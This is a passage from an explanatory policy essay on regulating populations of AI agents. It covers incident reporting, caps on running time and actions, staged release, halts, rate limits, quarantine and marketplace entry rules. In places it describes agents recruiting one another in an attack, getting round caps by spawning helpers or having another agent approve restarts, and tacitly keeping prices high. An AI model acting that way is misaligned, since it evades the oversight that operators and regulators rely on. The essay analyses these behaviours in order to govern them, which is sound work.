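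However, the definition still starts from an agent that breaks its operator's limits. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied followed their instructions, and neither they nor the medicine buyers compromised any controls. A company could follow the federal practices fully and have nothing to report in either case. Because the practices mainly cover agents that misbehave, they can miss the many emergent risks that come from agents behaving as their owners want.

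The practices also need to clarify how they treat outside influence. They do not count actions directed by an adversarial source, such as a website containing hidden instructions, as primary causes of a control incident. In the Hugging Face attack, agents recruited and instructed each other. If a company could classify a message from one of its own agents as an adversarial source, it could argue that only the first agent had caused a control incident and the other 700 had been misled. NIST could prevent this by stating that messages within a group of agents do not count as an adversarial source.

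### Too many reports, secrecy and self-incrimination

Mandatory reporting of near misses could overwhelm an authority with trivial cases. If 1% of 20,000 test agents tried to exceed their permissions, one test would produce 200 reports. To avoid this, companies could group events with a common cause, so that one report covers all 200 attempts and gives their number and the most serious example. Arnold and Llerena also suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and fast notice only for the few that need an immediate response. In an urgent case, a company could send a short notice first and the details after containing the problem.

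This objection is fairly weak for frontier developers, because there are few of them and they have staff who can write reports. It is much stronger for the thousands of ordinary firms that use agents. A pharmacy, for example, can't investigate every strange order. A voluntary five-minute form would probably produce more useful information from such firms than a legal duty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work side by side.

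It is harder to decide how much of a report to keep secret, because a full account of an attack may help others repeat it and may reveal how a company trains its models. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. But outside experts have contributed much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face attack, which was possible only because the companies published some information. A reasonable compromise is for the authority to receive the full report and publish a summary without the technical details that would help an attacker.

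Confidential reports can also fail to reach the agencies that could use them. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models. This is a particular problem for joint incidents, because each state may hold a report from only one of the companies involved. Some sharing already has a legal basis in the EU's AI Act, which allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under agreements.

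Companies may also fear that a candid report will be used against them. Hoefer observes that a document explaining what failed, and what engineers knew beforehand, would be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a court could still consider the facts in the report.

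*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed safe harbours that protect companies from liability arising from their participation in reporting. Aviation has a narrower safe harbour. American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it to a NASA-run system within ten days, though this does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could reduce a regulator's fine without affecting victims' claims. In the earlier irrigation case, Company X could report the flood without fear of a penalty, and the neighbour could still sue for the ruined seed.

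A report on a joint incident exposes other companies as well as the one that files it. If X describes how the three margins added up, it also gives the authority evidence about Y and Z. Competition authorities have long used this by offering leniency to the first cartel member to confess, which gives every member a reason to hurry. An AI regulator could protect only companies that report within a set time of learning about an incident. X would then have a reason to report before it knew everything, and Y and Z could not rely on its silence.

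Protecting a company that reports an incident is hardest to justify when the company has profited from the harm. A retailer that suspects its pricing agent of keeping prices high together with a rival's agent has little reason to investigate, let alone report it. Without some protection, it would be giving the authority evidence against itself, but complete protection would let it keep the money. An authority could waive the fine but require the retailer to change the agent. It could also make the retailer give up the extra profit from the day it became suspicious, so that the retailer would lose money by waiting.

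## Deployment rules based on duration

Incident reporting fails when a company has not noticed a harm or does not want to disclose it. A duration-based rule sets requirements according to how long agents run or have been in use. It takes effect after a set time or count, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

Five deployment rules are based on duration, and most have an equivalent in road safety. Lorry drivers in the EU must take a break after driving for four and a half hours, driving licences expire, many countries place tighter limits on new drivers, and older cars need regular inspections. The table lists the five rules for AI agents.

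| Rule | Harm it targets | Likely enforcer | Ways to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap: an agent stops after a set time or number of actions until a person restarts it | Abandoned agents, and long chains of actions that nobody checks | The company that hosts the agent | Start a new copy with the same notes, or let another agent approve the restart |
| Expiring permission: the right to use agents for a purpose lapses unless an authority renews it | Uses that turn out badly but that nobody gets round to stopping | The authority that gave permission | Apply again under another company's name |
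| Staged release: limits loosen as experience accumulates | Faults that would hurt many people if everyone got the agent at once | The authority, using the company's records | Pick easy cases for the early stages |
| Matching test: a test lasts as long as the planned deployment | Faults that take weeks to appear | Whoever certifies the agent before release | Declare a short deployment, then keep extending it |
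| Regular reassessment: someone examines the agents again at fixed intervals | Gradual change in the agents or in the population around them | An auditor or regulator | Make risky changes just after a review |

### Caps on running time and on actions

In 2024 Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, called for agents that expire. In the podcast episode *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), he bases the idea on how the internet handles lost data. Data travels in packets, which routers pass along. Badly configured routers can send a packet round in circles for ever, so each packet carries a number called its "time to live". Every router lowers the number by one, and the router that brings it to zero discards the packet. Zittrain wants agents to stop similarly after a certain number of steps, until a person restarts them. Some kinds of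 agent could have more steps than others, and a visible label would warn people about an agent allowed a million steps.

A circling packet is a small emergent failure, because each router follows its own table and the loop arises only from how the tables combine. The packet's time-to-live limit reduces the damage without anyone having to find the cause, although it does not repair the routers. A cap on how long agents can run is attractive mainly for the same reason.

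Zittrain is most concerned about agents that keep running after their owners have lost interest. Someone could pay $500 for an agent to harass a person wherever their name appears online, and then forget the grudge. A subscription would give the owner regular chances to stop the agent and leave a payment trail, but the owner could buy ten years of computing in advance. A time limit suits this case well because people rarely restart something they have forgotten. Hosting companies could enforce the limit by asking customers every month whether an agent should continue. It would do little about owners who still want the harm, run the agent at home, or have a second agent answer the monthly question.

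*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a cap on actions instead of time. Laws such as the EU AI Act use a model's training compute as a rough sign of its danger. Osogami argues that this misses agents whose abilities come from reasoning during use. That reasoning is hard to measure because several copies of an agent can search for a solution in parallel, and one agent can store a result for another to use later. Actions are easier to observe. Developers can exclude any action that would be catastrophic on its own, such as launching a nuclear weapon, but thousands of individually harmless actions might still lead to disaster.

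Under the simplest version of the rule, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. If sequences of up to 1,000 actions have proved safe, agents may take 1,001, after which they must either stop or continue under careful human supervision. A regulator could count only actions that affect the outside world. Developers or deployers would submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences were safe.

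The rule assumes that risk changes only gradually as sequences get longer. This is plausible for a single agent, although nobody could test every sequence, since ten permitted actions allow 10 billion sequences of length ten. For several agents, Osogami replaces the sequence with an "action graph", which records all their actions and how these depend on one another. Graphs of N actions become acceptable once those of N − 1 have proved very safe. The assumption is much less plausible here, because a population's behaviour can change abruptly at a threshold. In the word-choice experiments by Flint and colleagues, one extra agent could reverse a group's preference.

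Someone also has to build the graph of the agents' actions. A central controller can do this for its own agents, and agents that cooperate openly can tell each other what they have done. Osogami admits to having no solution for agents that collaborate "implicitly by chance", which is how many emergent risks arise. The 500 purchasing agents that emptied the medicine warehouses placed one order each and never exchanged a message. No reasonable cap on a single agent would have stopped them, and nobody would have known to join their actions into one graph. Osogami designed the proposal to prevent human extinction, though, and offers it as a baseline for further research.

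A more practical weakness is how actions are counted. Routers count a packet's hops, but Osogami suggests that agents could count their own actions. Developers would also define what counts as one action, and an agent can set off thousands of operations with a single command to run a program. It can also start helpers, each with a fresh count. The cap would work better if the hosting company counted the actions and helpers shared their parent's remaining allowance. An agent with 200 actions left could then give four helpers 50 actions each, rather than 200 each.

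### Permissions that expire and limits that loosen

Utah already uses expiring permissions and staged release. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), a state office can temporarily relax a rule that stands in the way of a company's AI product. The first permission lasts at most 12 months, and a 2026 amendment lets the office extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The company must show that it has limited the scale and duration of its test to suit the risk. The office can end the permission at any time for any reason. If nobody renews it, the ordinary rule applies again, whereas most products stay on the market unless an authority acts to remove them.

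The EU AI Act has narrower time limits. Certificates from outside assessors expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, unless a reassessment supports an extension. But most providers of systems on the Annex III list of high-risk uses assess their own products and need no certificate. The Act also lets providers test such systems in real-world conditions before release, normally for up to six months, with one possible six-month extension. Neither Utah's statute nor the EU Act limits how long an individual agent may run or requires a test to last as long as the deployment.

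In October 2026, Nolla Health began letting an AI prescribe acne treatments with Utah's permission. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments for adults, and it cannot treat severe acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot has three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. In the third stage, a physician checks a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

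The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages differently, with two physicians approving each prescription in the first, weekly reviews in the second and monthly samples in the third. The binding protocol is in a schedule to the contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), and the company cannot change it without the state's signature.

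The conditions for moving between stages matter more than these differences. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and never miss a situation in which its rules require it to stop. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes pilots as advancing "on evidence, not on schedule". Pilots can also move backwards, because the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. The office's guidance, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, asks applicants to plan for this return.

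The early stages can find common faults but may miss rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 200, it would have a 61% chance of making none among the 100 patients in the first stage and an 8% chance of making none among the 500 in the second. That risk is tolerable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm. A regulator would need far more cases before letting an AI prescribe blood thinners.

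Utah's older pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows how easily a regulator can count the wrong thing. Doctronic could originally leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but the office changed this to 250 for each group of medications. Under the old rule, an AI that had renewed 245 prescriptions for blood pressure and five for asthma could have advanced on both. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that the state's medical licensing board called in April for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The office has since met the board to work through its concerns.

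Staged release works well for acne because patients hardly affect one another, so 500 safe cases are good evidence about the next 500. Clindamycin, an antibiotic on Nolla's list, may be an exception because widespread use could encourage resistance.

Agents that react to one another are harder to release in stages. Suppose an authority had first let only 100 of the 500 purchasing agents buy medicine. A few bulk orders might not have lowered the stock fast enough to alarm the other agents. The first stage would then have gone smoothly, and the run would have begun only after the remaining 400 joined. Smaller steps would reduce the danger. If the number of agents grew by half each time, from 100 to 150 and then 225, a run at the third step would take 18,000 of the 40,000 packs and leave plenty for the hospitals.

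The vendors would have to take these steps together, though. If five vendors each start with only 100 agents, the market has 500 on the first day. Utah's agreements do not solve this problem, because each covers a single named company.

### How large a test would have to be

Most experiments on groups of agents have been short. Akkil and colleagues compare their 15-day Emergence World with two earlier simulated societies. Smallville covered up to seven simulated days, and Project Sid ran for four hours. Requiring tests to last as long as deployments would therefore be a big change, but tests would also need enough agents.

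In the all-Claude town, ten agents ran for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, without a crime. If every agent-day carries the same independent chance p of a violation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.02. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.02 violations per agent-day. The rule of three, which approximates this bound as 3/n after n trials without an event, gives the same result.

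Suppose a company uses 10,000 such agents for 30 days, or 300,000 agent-days. At the upper bound, there would be 6,000 violations. The true number might be zero, but the test cannot rule out thousands. Extending the test to match the 30-day deployment would only halve the bound, to 3,000. To lower the bound to ten violations, the company would need 90,000 agent-days without a violation. Testing 3,000 agents would take 30 days, but testing ten would take almost 25 years.

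Even this assumes that violations grow only in proportion to the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million. If violations come from dealings between pairs, the test covered 45 pairs for 15 days, or 675 pair-days, and the upper bound is 3/675 violations per pair-day. If each of the 10,000 agents deals with 20 others, there are 100,000 active pairs, and the bound for 30 days is about 13,000 violations. If every agent dealt with every other, the bound would be more than six million.

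The assumption of independence is also wrong for agents in the same town, because they share the same rules, news and history. One theft can provoke another in retaliation, and without a first theft there is nothing to retaliate against. The 150 quiet agent-days may therefore partly reflect the single fact that this town stayed quiet.

Survey statisticians correct for such repetition by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If ρ were only 0.1, the 150 agent-days would be equivalent to about nine independent ones. The rule of three is too rough for such a small sample, but the exact formula gives a bound of 0.27 violations per agent-day, or more than 80,000 over the whole deployment. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and a tester would have to estimate the real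 value from many separate towns.

If ρ were 1, the whole town would count as one observation, and one quiet town is compatible with up to 95% of such towns turning violent. Akkil and colleagues ran each type of town several times and saw similar patterns, which adds some evidence. Five quiet towns would still be compatible with up to 45% turning violent, and it would take 59 to bring that upper bound below 5%.

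With 9,000 agent-days, a tester could run 60 separate towns of ten agents for 15 days, or one town of 600 agents for the same 15 days. The 60 towns provide independent evidence, so they give a better estimate of how often small groups fail, but they cannot reveal problems that appear only in large populations. The large town might reveal such problems, so a careful tester would want some tests of each kind.

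Results from long tests also go out of date, because a new model can behave very differently in a team from its predecessor, as Shen and colleagues found with two versions of Claude Opus. By the time a year-long test of the older version had finished, few companies would still have wanted to use the agents it certified.

### Whether risk grows with time

An agent with a 0.1% chance of causing harm each day has a 3% chance over a month and a 31% chance over a year. Thirty agents that each run for one day carry the same total risk as one agent that runs for 30 days. Capping running time and restarting agents therefore reduces risk only if an agent's daily risk rises as the run gets longer.

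The table compares 100 agents that run continuously for 30 days with 100 that restart every day. It assumes that each restart fully restores an agent to its first-day state.

| Daily risk for each agent | Expected harms without restarts | Expected harms with daily restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1% on the first day, rising by 0.1 percentage points a day | 47 | 3 |
| 1% on the first day and 0.1% afterwards | 4 | 30 |

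The last pattern is familiar from engineering, where new machines often fail more until someone finds the early faults. An agent that joins an unfamiliar company may also make most of its mistakes on the first day, before it has notes on how things work. If a daily restart erased those notes, the agent could make the same mistakes every day.

Emergence World does not settle which pattern is typical. Akkil and colleagues describe crime in the Gemini town as growing almost linearly, which suggests a constant daily rate, and crime in the mixed town as rising quickly and then levelling off. However, their automated detector found that most of the crimes in both towns occurred after the first week, which suggests that the rate rose for a time. Regulators should not assume from this evidence that all agents become more dangerous the longer they run.

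A duration cap makes most sense when the problem comes from the agent's own context. For example, old material can crowd out the original instructions, and restarting with an empty context would remove that material.

Caps can also hide faults that develop slowly. If no agent may run for more than a week, nobody learns what happens on the tenth day until the limit rises for everyone. Makers of aircraft engines watch the engines with the most flying hours especially closely, because these are likely to show wear first. A regulator could likewise let a few closely watched agents run longer than the general limit. Osogami suggests raising the cap on actions in a similar way, by using agents at the current limit for a while and extending it only if they prove very safe. A few agents would not reveal faults that arise only in a large population, however long they ran.

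### What survives a restart

A population of agents can outlast every agent in it. If 100 agents have a seven-day cap and start on different days, about 14 stop each day and new ones replace them. After a week, none of the original agents remains, but a false statement may remain in their shared files. In experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, a temporary group of agents could permanently change a population's opinion. The message board behind the attack on Hugging Face also outlasted individual runs, although the attack faded once the main coordinators' runs had ended. A cap can therefore remove the agents that coordinate a harmful effort, but it may leave behind everything their successors need to resume it.

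Agents in Emergence World have a record of events, diaries, and a separate store of relationships, which includes alliances, conflicts and levels of trust. Restarting an agent with these memories would reset its running time but preserve its conflicts. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied also wrote notes for their next turn, so a new copy with the old notes could continue to avoid a price war. Even without the notes, the new copy would enter a market in which its rival was still charging a high price.

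A regulator could require companies to put expiry dates on certain notes that agents share. For example, if a note in a shared file lists a supplier as out of stock, agents could rely on it for a day and would then have to check again. This might be better than requiring companies to erase an agent's memory at every restart, which would also destroy useful knowledge, such as an insurance agent's record of its open claims. Expiry dates would slow the spread of old errors without erasing everything the agents had learned.

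### Choosing what to count

Calendar time is often a poor measure of exposure. An agent that checks a mailbox once a day takes 365 actions in a year, while agents in one of Anthropic's experiments sent 2.4 million requests in a single run. Osogami's count of actions accounts for this difference better, and Utah's stages avoid much of the problem by counting patients instead of months. Actions also differ in how much harm they can do, and one bulk order for medicine can do more than a thousand web searches. A cap for purchasing agents could therefore limit both how many orders they place and how much they buy before a person checks.

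Growth is a particular problem for reassessment at fixed intervals. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require annual independent audits of large developers. But active users of OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the number would grow 25-fold in a year, and an auditor returning after 12 months would find a very different population from the one examined before.

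A better rule would require reassessment whenever the number of agents doubled, a new model replaced the old one, or the agents gained access to a new market. A yearly review could remain as a backstop. If the number of Codex agents grew as fast as the number of users, this rule would have required two reviews in those six months. It would still miss growth spread across many companies. Ten vendors could each expand by 50% without triggering a reassessment, even if their customers' agents all bought from the same warehouse.

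## Rules that act on the whole population

A limit at the warehouse would close this gap. If the medicine wholesalers let each buyer take at most 20 packs a night, the 500 agents could take only 10,000 of the 40,000 packs, no matter how many vendors supplied the agents. Such a rule limits what the agents do together without anyone having to find a fault in an individual agent. American stock exchanges have had rules like this since 1988, and regulators tightened them after a crash in 2010.

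### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) jointly investigated the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their main findings to 30 September 2010. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection in case the shares it held fell. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to extracts from the findings on TraderPlanet, the program aimed to account for 9% of trading. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that it based this share on the previous minute's volume and ignored the price.

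High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. If the volume doubles from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, a program set to sell 9% of the volume sells 3,600 a minute instead of 1,800. The fund's program could therefore sell faster just as long-term buyers were running out. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that by 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Long-term sellers as a group had sold about 80,000, and long-term buyers had taken only about 50,000.

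At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to rise, although the fund's program went on selling until 2:51. There was a second crisis in individual shares, because many automated traders had withdrawn and orders were filled against whatever offers were left. According to TraderPlanet's extracts, over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

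Tested alone, the fund's program would probably have looked cautious, since it spread a large sale over time and kept to a modest share of the market. The regulators blamed interaction, and one lesson from their report, quoted by Benzinga, is that automated selling programs and trading algorithms can together quickly drain a market of buyers. The existing market-wide halts did not take effect because they required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9%.

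### What regulators changed afterwards

The table shows the main safeguards that regulators adopted or tightened.

| Safeguard | How it works | What is known of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in one share (2010) | Trading stops for five minutes after a 10% price swing within five minutes | A single mistaken trade could set it off, and price bands replaced it |
| Price bands (from 2013) | Nobody can trade outside a band around the recent average price, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes | Bands block absurd prices, but on 24 August 2015 they caused nearly 1,300 pauses, which made some funds harder to price |
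| Halt of the whole market (tightened in 2013) | Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% | Of the four days in March 2020 with a halt, the index ended three with a loss greater than 7% |
| Kill switch | A firm, broker or exchange cancels all of one trader's open orders and blocks new ones | It stops a faulty program only if somebody notices the fault and uses the switch |

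CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the pause in trading one share applied across all American stock markets. During the crash, by contrast, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading on its own. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this worsened the crash because other exchanges kept trading under different rules.

In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders and lost the firm about $460 million in 45 minutes, which showed the importance of a kill switch. A US rule already required brokers to have automatic checks on their orders, and the SEC later fined Knight for breaking it. The EU has required trading firms to have a kill switch since 2018.

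The five-second pause on 6 May appeared to work, but it is only one case, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. A badly designed halt can also do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. This gave traders a reason to sell before trading stopped, and the market closed early on two of the first four days. Regulators then dropped the rule.

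### Prices that rise without an agreement

A halt can interrupt a sudden collapse, but pricing agents can keep prices too high without any sudden movement to trigger one. The laws normally used against high prices among competitors depend on finding an agreement. American law bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law bans agreements and "concerted practices". A shopkeeper who sees a rival's price and independently decides to match it breaks neither law. There is good reason to allow this, because a court can order two firms to stop discussing prices but can hardly order a shop to ignore a rival's prices.

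The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied only watched and responded to each other's prices, so their conduct was lawful under this distinction. According to Baronchelli, a regularity keeps such prices up, and "no one has signed it".

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another business to adopt its recommended price. It also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because a complaint need only show that an agreement is plausible and does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

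Two shops whose agents run on the same language model might meet this definition. But if neither shop agreed to anything or coerced anyone, AB 325 would not make their high prices illegal. New York went further in 2025 by restricting landlords' use of software that combines several landlords' data to recommend rents, but that law covers only housing. Both laws are much better suited to a shared pricing service than to separate agents that learn to avoid a price war.

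A regulator could instead restrict how sellers change prices. In 2011 Austria limited petrol stations to one price rise a day, at noon, while allowing price cuts at any time. A similar rule for agents would slow the return to high prices after a price war, and the regulator would not have to prove that sellers had an agreement. But sellers might also cut prices less readily if they had to wait to raise them again.

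### Proposals to govern the setting

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose building markets for agents with such restraints from the start. They classify agent economies by whether somebody designed them and by their permeability, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy. They expect that the default economy will be undesigned and highly permeable, so a crash among agents could spread to people's savings and jobs. A separate currency for agents could provide some insulation, although a completely sealed economy would be useless. No single company can choose how permeable the whole economy is, because that depends on what everyone else connects to it.

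A second paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), is about the more distant danger that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) might first arise from many less capable agents that combine their skills. The paper proposes four layers of defence: market design, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

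As Tomašev and colleagues state, the layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently misses 10% of dangerous events, all four miss the same event one time in 10,000, but if they share a blind spot, they could all miss close to 10%. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, explain why good agents alone would not be enough. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten return with a full catch, so fewer captains have reason to turn back the next day. Bariach and Law want to keep up the work on making individual agents safe and invest just as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents meet.

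The medicine shortage posed the same problem, since a pharmacy whose agent showed restraint would have had smaller reserves than its competitors. A harbour that refused to buy fish caught after a warning would remove the ten boats' advantage, and a limit on orders at the warehouse would remove the advantage of pharmacies that stockpiled. These rules would work whether or not the captains or agents had good values, but only if every boat had to sell at the harbour and every pharmacy had to buy from the warehouse.

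Baronchelli would prefer to divide powers among institutions, as financial markets do, and rejects Thomas Hobbes's view that people can escape disorder only by submitting to a single sovereign. He expects instead that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. He also asks whether a person harmed by many agents' joint behaviour could reach somebody with the authority to put it right. In the medicine example, wholesalers could ration stock, payment firms could hold suspicious purchases, and a health authority could decide which patients come first. This seems safer than giving one body every power, provided somebody decides in advance which institution prevails when their orders conflict.

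### Halts

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes halts that start automatically when, for example, agents suddenly trade much more often or one group takes over a shared resource. The response would begin with higher fees or slower service for the most active agents and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. Somebody would then have to classify the problem, and if necessary contain it, before full operation resumed.

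Pauses work in share trading partly because a low price attracts buyers, and the pause gives them time to arrive. Many agent failures would not correct themselves during a pause. Pausing the medicine orders would not bring in more packs, and agents acting on a false statement would still act on it after an hour's pause. For these failures, a pause is useful only if people use the time to intervene, such as by rationing the stock or correcting the shared file.

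If 500 agents save up their orders during a halt and send them all when it ends, the run starts again. To avoid this, the wholesalers could let 50 agents back at a time and check the stock after each group.

### Rate limits

A rate limit slows agents without stopping them. It can be a fixed maximum number of requests or a small charge per request, like the taxes that some economists have proposed to discourage rapid financial trading. At a tenth of a cent per request, an agent that sends 500 requests a day would pay 50 cents a day, while a program that sends 30 a second, as some did in Anthropic's bandwidth experiment, would pay $108 an hour.

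The same charge would not have prevented the medicine shortage, because each pharmacy's agent needed only one request to order 80 packs. The limit has to apply to whatever is scarce, in that case medicine. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to a shared database, where an agent would pay more to add text that is 95% redundant than to add new text. This would protect the quality of other agents' searches, but it would require a good measure of redundancy, and redundancy is sometimes useful.

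In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) proposes limiting the number of agents instead. He wants to outlaw large swarms because people can probably keep track of fewer than ten agents. His rule would have banned the message board behind the Hugging Face attack, but also the group of about 10,000 agents that OpenAI used to solve a mathematical problem. It would not have applied to the medicine buyers if each pharmacy and clinic ran one agent.

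### Quarantine of one group

Quarantine separates one group of agents from the rest so that the others can continue operating. Partial quarantine can be enough. In the earlier cascade example, where agents had four onward links, each failure caused 1.2 further failures on average. Blocking one link in four lowers the average to 0.9, so the cascade dies out.

In November 1988, the internet's first major worm, a program by the student Robert Morris, infected about 6,000 computers within a day, roughly a tenth of the internet (Azhar, 2026, *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*). Some institutions improvised a quarantine by disconnecting themselves for days. This protected their machines but also blocked emails that explained how to remove the worm. A quarantine for agents should therefore leave a channel open for corrections.

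*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests preparing the divisions in advance, with separate sub-markets and monitored gateways between them. It also points out that stopping an agent requires tracking any work the agent has delegated, since its helpers would otherwise continue outside the quarantine. A late quarantine may not undo the damage, because De Marzo and colleagues found that a group's influence can outlast its removal.

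### Entry conditions for a marketplace

A marketplace can refuse agents that do not meet its conditions. Tomašev and colleagues would require a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, a safety certificate that needs renewal, and a registered role that determines which tools and data the agent can use. *Virtual Agent Economies* considers making transactions with unregistered agents illegal. Common standards for identity are still at an early stage. *Agents of Chaos* notes that NIST announced an initiative in February 2026 that prioritises agent identity, authorisation and security.

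An agent might also have to leave a deposit, which it would lose for malicious or negligent behaviour. If the market detects one case of cheating in ten, a $1,000 deposit deters only cheating worth less than about $100. The deposit also does little about emergent harm, because an AI judge would examine the purchasing agents one at a time, find neither malice nor negligence, and return all 500 deposits.

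Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless every agent must pass the checks to enter the market. But strict conditions could exclude people who cannot afford a good agent. Baronchelli describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $38 with a weaker agent and $65 with a stronger one, and people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. A market could require sellers to disclose which model represents them, which would at least reveal the difference.

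### Required diversity of models

A marketplace could cap the share of agents that run on any one model. Suppose 500 agents order from a stock of 40,000 packs of medicine, and a flaw in one model makes each agent using it order 80 packs while the others order 20. If half of the agents use the flawed model, they take 20,000 packs and the others take 5,000, which leaves 15,000. With a 25% cap, the agents using the flawed model take 10,000 and the others take 7,500, which leaves 22,500.

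The cap reduces how much can fail at once, but makes it more likely that something will fail. If each model has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one model in the market is flawed is 5% with one model and 19% with four. This trade-off is good when partial failures are easy to absorb and a total failure is not, but poor if a single bad group can harm everyone else.

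Models with different names may also behave alike, as research on the similarity of their answers suggests. A cap would also force some firms to use a model they consider worse. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends research into how to keep agent populations diverse, but sets no quota. A quota based on brand names would be premature until somebody can measure how often two models fail together, though a hospital system could still sensibly keep a second supplier.

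### Who could pull the lever

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, one of the programs in Anthropic's bandwidth experiment could have sent about 1,050 more requests. Noticing a problem can take much longer than 35 seconds, and it took more than a week for the Hugging Face attack.

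The system can stop only OpenAI's own jobs. If half of a population of agents runs on another company's models, OpenAI can't stop that half, and no one can issue a halt order that works across all providers. There is also no central way to shut down models that people run on their own computers.

The table applies the three tiers of governance to each instrument.

| Instrument | One organisation | Shared platform | Open environment |
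|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The organisation | The platform | Nobody for the whole population, though a provider can stop its own service |
| Rate limit | The organisation | The platform | Each website, for its own visitors |
| Quarantine | The organisation | The platform | Nobody, though each organisation can withdraw its own agents or block others |
| Entry conditions | The organisation | The platform | Each party for its own dealings, unless a law requires registration |
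| Diversity | The organisation | The platform | Nobody |

Reid and colleagues find that at each tier, controls are further beyond a single organisation's reach and depend more on shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action. In an open environment, a company can restrict what its own agents do or take part in governance that emerges from many independent bodies, but neither option lets it halt or quarantine everyone else's agents. Reid and colleagues also identify gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. They make no policy recommendations, but such gaps are the strongest reason for a government to act.

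Financial markets are only a limited guide to regulating agents in an open environment. American shares trade on several venues, but every venue has a regulator, known members and common rules for halting trading. Brokers are responsible for the orders they pass on, and an official feed publishes current prices to everyone. On the open internet, an agent blocked by one website can go to another or return under a new name. There may also be no measure that, like a falling share price, could trigger a halt.

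Even the shared price feed can fail. ForexLive (2010) reports that during the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were at least 5 to 20 seconds late. In August 2013, an overloaded feed stopped trading on Nasdaq for three hours. The market analogy therefore fits best in places that already resemble exchanges, such as online marketplaces, payment networks and the wholesalers' ordering system.

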